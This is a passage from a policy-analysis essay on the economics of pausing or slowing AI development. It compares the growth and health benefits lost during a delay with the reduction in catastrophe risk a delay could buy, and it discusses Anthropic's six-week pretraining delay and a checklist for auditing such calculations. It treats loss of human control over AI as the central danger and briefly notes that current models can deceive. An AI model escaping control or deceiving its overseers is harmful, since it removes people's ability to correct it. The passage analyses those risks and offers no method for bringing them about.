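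But even a little concern for the future lowers the break-even substantially. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths and only living people count, the break-even is 0.75 points. It halves to about 0.4 points if extinction is twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, and falls to 0.075 points if extinction is ten times as bad. So a person can accept a much longer delay than Bostrom's 2026 model suggests without counting trillions of possible lives.

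#### Low discounting when AI lengthens lives

Jones found that caring more about the future can lower or raise the risk people accept, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. He lowered his model's discount rate by 1.45 percentage points and assumed that AI brings infinite consumption. Without longer lives, the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halved the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 percent.

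In the second case, births continue at the same rate while deaths fall, so the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. With hardly any discounting, that extra growth makes the future with AI far more valuable than the future without it. Jones argues that the result doesn't depend on endless population growth and gives an example where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, which justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, still very high but much less than 91 percent. If food, land or energy limited the number of people alive at once, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the gain in total years of life could vanish.

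His figures are again for a choice between building the AI and never building it. Applying the same model to a one-year delay gives a different pattern:

| Infinite consumption, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk | One-year break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting, lives no longer | 7.1% | 0.29 points |
| Ordinary discounting, death rate halved | 30% | 0.72 points |
| Low discounting, lives no longer | 3.1% | 0.08 points |
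| Low discounting, death rate halved | 91% | 0.51 points |

Low discounting lowers the break-even risk reduction for a delay in both cases. A one-year delay gives up only a year of the benefit from longer lives, while never building the AI would give up all of it. The 91 percent figure therefore doesn't count against a short delay that would reduce the risk by one percentage point.

### Which assumption moves the break-even most

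| What changes | One-year break-even | Highest compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Growth forecast, measured in money | 0.006 to 9.7 points | over 1,500 times |
| Growth forecast, γ = 2, lives no longer | 0.005 to 0.25 points | about 50 times |
| Growth forecast, γ = 2, death rate halved | 0.51 to 0.70 points | 1.4 times |
| Share of deaths AI prevents, from a tenth to nearly all | 0.075 to 0.75 points | 10 times |
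| Whose lives count, from living people only to a billion years of future people | 0.75 to 0.0000001 points | 7.5 million times |

The weight given to future generations can move the break-even the most. Whether the growth forecast matters more than longer lives depends on risk aversion. At γ = 2, raising growth from the lowest forecast to 30 percent a year adds about a quarter of a point to the break-even, while halving the death rate adds about half a point. With log utility (γ = 1), the same increase in growth adds more than a full point, so the growth forecast matters more.

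Medical gains and economic growth are also linked, since an AI that could cure ageing would probably speed up other research. But large medical gains could come with modest growth. Someone who accepts the surveyed economists' modest forecast for the rapid scenario could still believe that a year's delay would lead to tens of millions more deaths.

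## Comparing the break-even with what a delay can achieve

If AI brings 30 percent growth, a one-year delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 9.7 percentage points if lost income is measured in money, or by 0.25 points if it is measured in welfare with a risk aversion (γ) of 2. Whether a delay would be worthwhile depends on how likely such growth is and how much safer AI would become in a year.

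### Combining the forecasts

Few people are certain of a single forecast. Suppose someone gives Acemoglu's forecast a 90 percent chance and ten years of 30 percent growth a 10 percent chance. In money, the average break-even for a one-year delay is:

0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 9.7 = 0.98 points

More than 99 percent of this comes from the explosive case, so even someone who thinks explosive growth unlikely can't leave it out.

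The break-even of 0.98 points is based on the assumption that AI is equally dangerous in both cases. But Acemoglu's forecast describes tools that nobody expects to kill everyone. If a catastrophe is possible only in the explosive case, which has a 10 percent chance of happening, a delay has to lower the risk in that case by 0.98 / 0.1 = 9.8 points to break even. Someone who puts the risk in the explosive case at 5 percent would then find a one-year delay not worthwhile in monetary terms, even if it removed the risk entirely.

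At γ = 2, the same calculation gives an average of 0.03 points and a required cut of 0.30 points in the explosive case. The next table shows the results for other probabilities.

| Chance of explosive growth | Money: average break-even | Money: cut needed in the explosive case | γ = 2: average break-even | γ = 2: cut needed in the explosive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.9 points | 9.7 points | 0.13 points | 0.26 points |
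| 10% | 0.98 points | 9.8 points | 0.03 points | 0.30 points |
| 1% | 0.10 points | 10.3 points | 0.008 points | 0.8 points |

Measured in money, the cut in risk that a delay must achieve within the explosive case hardly changes with the chance of explosive growth. As that chance falls, the delay's expected cost and expected benefit shrink together. Two people can therefore disagree widely about the chance of explosive growth and still agree on whether to delay. At γ = 2 the chance matters more, because the income lost in the modest case makes up a larger part of the cost. A policy that did not delay the harmless tools would avoid that loss.

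Averaging the growth rates before compounding them gives the wrong break-even. Acemoglu's forecast adds 0.07 points a year and the explosive one adds 28, so the probability-weighted average is about 2.9 points. After ten years at that rate, the economy would be 32 percent larger than without AI, and the break-even would be 0.30 points, less than a third of the correct 0.98. The average rate leaves out most of the compounding, because explosive growth is about ten times as fast as the average but adds more than 30 times as much output over ten years.

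At γ = 2 the shortcut errs in the other direction, giving 0.12 points, four times the correct figure, because the first few points of extra growth produce most of the welfare gain. The safe method is to calculate the loss from the delay under each forecast and then average the losses.

### What a month of waiting could buy

Gan works out month by month how much a pause could lower the risk. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI, whether or not everyone dies.

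The danger starts low and rises steeply, with three quarters of it in the last three months. Meanwhile the company spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, and each month of this research removes 8.3 percent of all the danger still to come. The value of pausing for a month is then:

value of a month = learning × danger ahead − danger of standing still

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to H = 1.386. Waiting a month at the start of the takeoff period lowers H by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, which reduces the probability from 75 to about 72 percent.

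The result depends on what the company does with the computing power it no longer uses to build stronger models. The risk reductions in this table come from Gan's formula.

| During the pause | Fall in risk from a one-month pause at the start | Month after which waiting raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power serves customers | 1.4 points | 14.8 |
| Safety research continues as usual | 3.0 points | 15.9 |
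| The freed computing power goes to safety research | 6.5 points | 16.7 |

In the last row, safety research gets 11 times as much computing power, but the company learns only about twice as fast because Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns. In the first row, the company still learns a little from watching its models in use.

Late in the period, waiting raises the risk because the current model is already dangerous to run and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce. A pause in this scenario therefore works best at the beginning. A 12-month pause then, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent.

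Gan also tests the case for pausing late, which Bostrom favours. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of what researchers learn from the first models doesn't apply to the last, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2. But starting later only lowers the remaining risk from 30 percent to 27, so timing matters much less than whether the pause happens.

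#### A guess about the answer among the inputs

All of these figures rest on judgment. Most come from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, which says it spent most of a week brainstorming and developing the proposals. The 75 percent is also much higher than many other estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10 percent.

The figure for safety research has the weakest support. The AI Futures Project judged that strict regulation would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. The model therefore isn't evidence that a year's pause would reduce the risk that much, because it takes a guess about that reduction as an input. It is more useful for showing how a pause's benefit varies with its timing and with how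 the freed computing power is used.

The next table shows how much the benefit of a one-month pause depends on these guesses. It applies Gan's formula to other values, assuming that safety research continues as usual and the pause comes at the start.

| Productivity of safety research | Starting risk 75% | Starting risk 5% |
|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | falls 3.0 points | falls 0.4 points |
| A tenth of that | falls 0.2 points | falls 0.03 points |
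| Zero | rises 0.06 points | rises 0.008 points |

The break-even for a one-month delay is about a twelfth of the break-even for a one-year delay. With 30 percent growth, it is 0.02 percentage points on the welfare test at γ = 2 and 0.8 points on the money test. At a starting risk of 5 percent, a month's pause easily passes the welfare test if Gan is right about safety research, and barely passes if research is a tenth as productive. It fails the money test in both cases. If only half of the cases where people lose control of AI killed everyone, the reductions in risk would count half as much against these break-evens.

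A government would have to act without knowing which row is right. Gan asks when it could promise both to keep the monthly danger below a fixed limit and to finish no more than 12 months late, so that a rival country can't overtake it. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan could keep both promises. One plan keeps both as long as research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed, but it leaves customers without AI services for 30 months.

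### When waiting prolongs the danger

A slowdown can be worse than a pause because it keeps people exposed for longer at every stage. One rule Gan examines cuts the share of computing power for capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent, which extends the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes companies do their research with older models raises it by 16.8 points because it slows the last and most dangerous stage.

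The reasoning follows Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026). Gan explains that they also distinguish the danger of running existing models from the danger of advancing to stronger ones. A slowdown prolongs the danger of running each model, and it makes the next advance safer only if somebody uses the time for safety research.

Growing computing power complicates this. A company that pauses for a year at the start resumes with four times as much computing power and then moves faster through the dangerous stages. In Gan's scenario, such a pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing from it. But this result is unreliable because it assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise the possibility that it does, in which case the faster progress after a pause could cancel the benefit.

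### How fast safety has to improve

Pauses are less beneficial in Houlden's extension of Jones's model. With 30 percent growth, his six-month pause leaves people slightly worse off in most cases. It helps only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause cuts annual risk from 1 to 0.9 percent, the larger of the two cuts he considers. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent. A low γ helps because people then run the AI for many years and benefit from the lower risk each year.

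He then let people choose the length of the pause, with the annual risk falling by about 10 percent for each year of waiting. The best pauses he reported include a five-year pause, which lowers the annual risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause, which lowers it to 0.27 percent. For most settings, he found that the best choice was not to pause.

These results omit some worthwhile pauses because of the coding error that Houlden reported in August 2025. His code searched for a local best instead of a global one, so it compared each pause length only with similar lengths. It could therefore choose no pause because a short pause was slightly worse, and miss a longer pause that was better than both. Houlden left the original table in place, so anyone who quotes it as evidence against pausing repeats the error.

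Gan and Houlden differ most in how much risk a year's delay removes, which is about 64 percent at Gan's rate and about 10 percent at Houlden's. From a starting risk of 5 percent, those are reductions of 3.2 and 0.5 percentage points. Under 30 percent growth at γ = 2, both reductions exceed the break-even if AI brings only income. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even is about 0.6 points, and Houlden's reduction falls just short. Both reductions are far below the 9.7 points required in the money calculation. Nobody has measured the true rate, which matters more to this comparison than most of the growth forecasts.

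#### Greenblatt's 0.1 percent

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has put his trade-off at about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk per year of delay. This appears to be the risk reduction he would want in return for postponing AI's benefits by a year, and it is lower than the break-even of 0.25 points at γ = 2.

Most of Greenblatt's first figure offsets the risk of an outside shock during the delay. He was imagining a world in which the US government already takes strong action against dangerous AI and has delayed it for many years. In that world, he sees about a 1 percent chance each year that some outside shock puts AI development under worse management, which could greatly raise the risk from AI. A further year of delay has to reduce risk enough to make up for that. Without such shocks, his figure is about 0.002 points, a fiftieth of the first.

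So the 0.1 points belong only in a calculation that doesn't count the dangers of waiting separately. The 0.002 points are far below any break-even for fast growth that counts only people alive today, but easy to reach for someone who gives weight to future generations. Existential risk also covers more than extinction, and Greenblatt thinks the difference could change the figure by a factor of two for someone who cares only about current lives.

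### Learning before a step that people can't reverse

A delay can also be worthwhile if it shows whether an AI is dangerous, even without making the AI safer. Suppose the starting risk is 5 percent, and a year of tests would expose one in ten dangerous systems. If developers hold back the systems that fail, the tests reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. That is twice the break-even of 0.25 points for 30 percent growth at γ = 2. The break-even falls to 0.15 points at a starting risk of 5 percent, because waiting also gives people an extra year of life if the AI proves deadly. False alarms would weaken the case for delay, because each one holds back a safe system.

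*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast to adopt a technology when its harms may be irreversible and people learn about them over time. It finds that adoption should be gradual, usually speeding up once the technology looks safe. It also finds that faster growth can be a reason to adopt more slowly, so a high growth forecast is not always an argument against delay. If the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, a fast-improving technology soon puts much more at stake, which makes it more valuable to learn about the harms first.

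People can learn from a pause only if they have something informative to study. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes today's models as a rich source of insight into what goes wrong, and says that an extra year or two of alignment work "could greatly reduce the risk". This is a good reason to expect more from a pause now than in 2023, but it provides no number to compare with a break-even.

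### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late November 2026 Anthropic announced its own delay of at least six weeks. It moved its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights (the files needed to copy it). He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

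Postponing the training run delays AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project's model puts the median delay in dangerous capabilities at only 2 to 3 days, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its other research. Researchers can keep improving their methods and using AI to help them, so the run will start later but with better methods.

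The table shows what the difference does to the break-even, using 30 percent growth and taking 2.5 days as the middle of the estimate.

| Delay entered in the calculation | Income lost per person | Break-even in money | Break-even at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, as announced | $112,000 | 1.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 2.5 days, the delay in capability | $6,600 | 0.07 points | 0.002 points |

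Opponents of Anthropic's decision would overstate its cost about 17-fold if they counted six weeks of lost growth. Supporters would overstate its benefit in the same way if they said it delayed dangerous AI by six weeks.

But Anthropic's staff have the full six weeks, not just those 2.5 days, to work on safety before training begins. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to projects that include alignment. A delay that slows progress very little and frees many people for safety work could be unusually worthwhile. We should estimate its downside from the delay in capability and its benefit from the safety work that people do.

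A delay's effect also depends on what would have happened without it and on what competitors do. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the real delay is close to zero. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor releases an equally capable model on schedule, the pause barely reduces either the benefits or the danger to the public.

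#### Delays longer than announced

A waiting period can also delay capabilities by more than its announced length, because it applies again to each new model. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next, and Anthropic is trying this with a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days.

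Lifland's median estimates for earlier milestones are that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that the ranges around both medians are very wide. The cost of lost growth depends mostly on when AI can do nearly all office work, while the danger may depend more on when AI research is fully automated, so the calculation may need two different delays for a single policy.

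None of these policies would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Gan limits the delay to about one year, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up. So a calculation for a five-year delay describes what a treaty could achieve, and its result doesn't apply to one company or country acting alone.

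### Checking a published calculation

Most errors in delay calculations leave a visible trace in the result or in the inputs.

| What to check | Symptom of an error |
|---|---|
| The cost and the danger belong to the same AI. | The author cites Acemoglu for the cost and human extinction for the danger, or explosive growth for the cost and today's chatbots for the danger. |
| The growth figure covers the right period. | Acemoglu's 0.7 percent appears as growth per year. |
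| A one-time gain stays a one-time gain. | The lost income keeps adding up long after the delayed economy should have caught up. |
| The threshold is for a delay. | The author uses the highest risk worth accepting, such as Bostrom's 97 percent, to reject a pause of a year. |
| The risks are of the same kind. | The author compares a cut in annual risk with a break-even for a one-time risk, or the required cut is larger than the starting risk. |
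| The author averaged costs, not growth rates. | The calculation uses a single middling rate, such as 5 percent, that none of the forecasters expects. |
| Extra income loses value as people get richer. | The cost of waiting a year exceeds the value of everyone's life, or changes greatly with the last year counted. |
| The benefits include health. | A forecast of tiny growth leads straight to the conclusion that waiting costs almost nothing. |
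| The delay is a delay in capability. | The number of weeks comes from a company's announcement or the text of a law. |
| Somebody uses the time to make AI safer or to learn about it. | The risk falls with every month that passes, and the author never says what researchers would do. |
| Waiting has dangers of its own. | The risk can only fall during the delay, however capable the existing models are. |
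| The result survives other guesses. | The author gives one figure for the fall in risk and doesn't try a tenth of it. |
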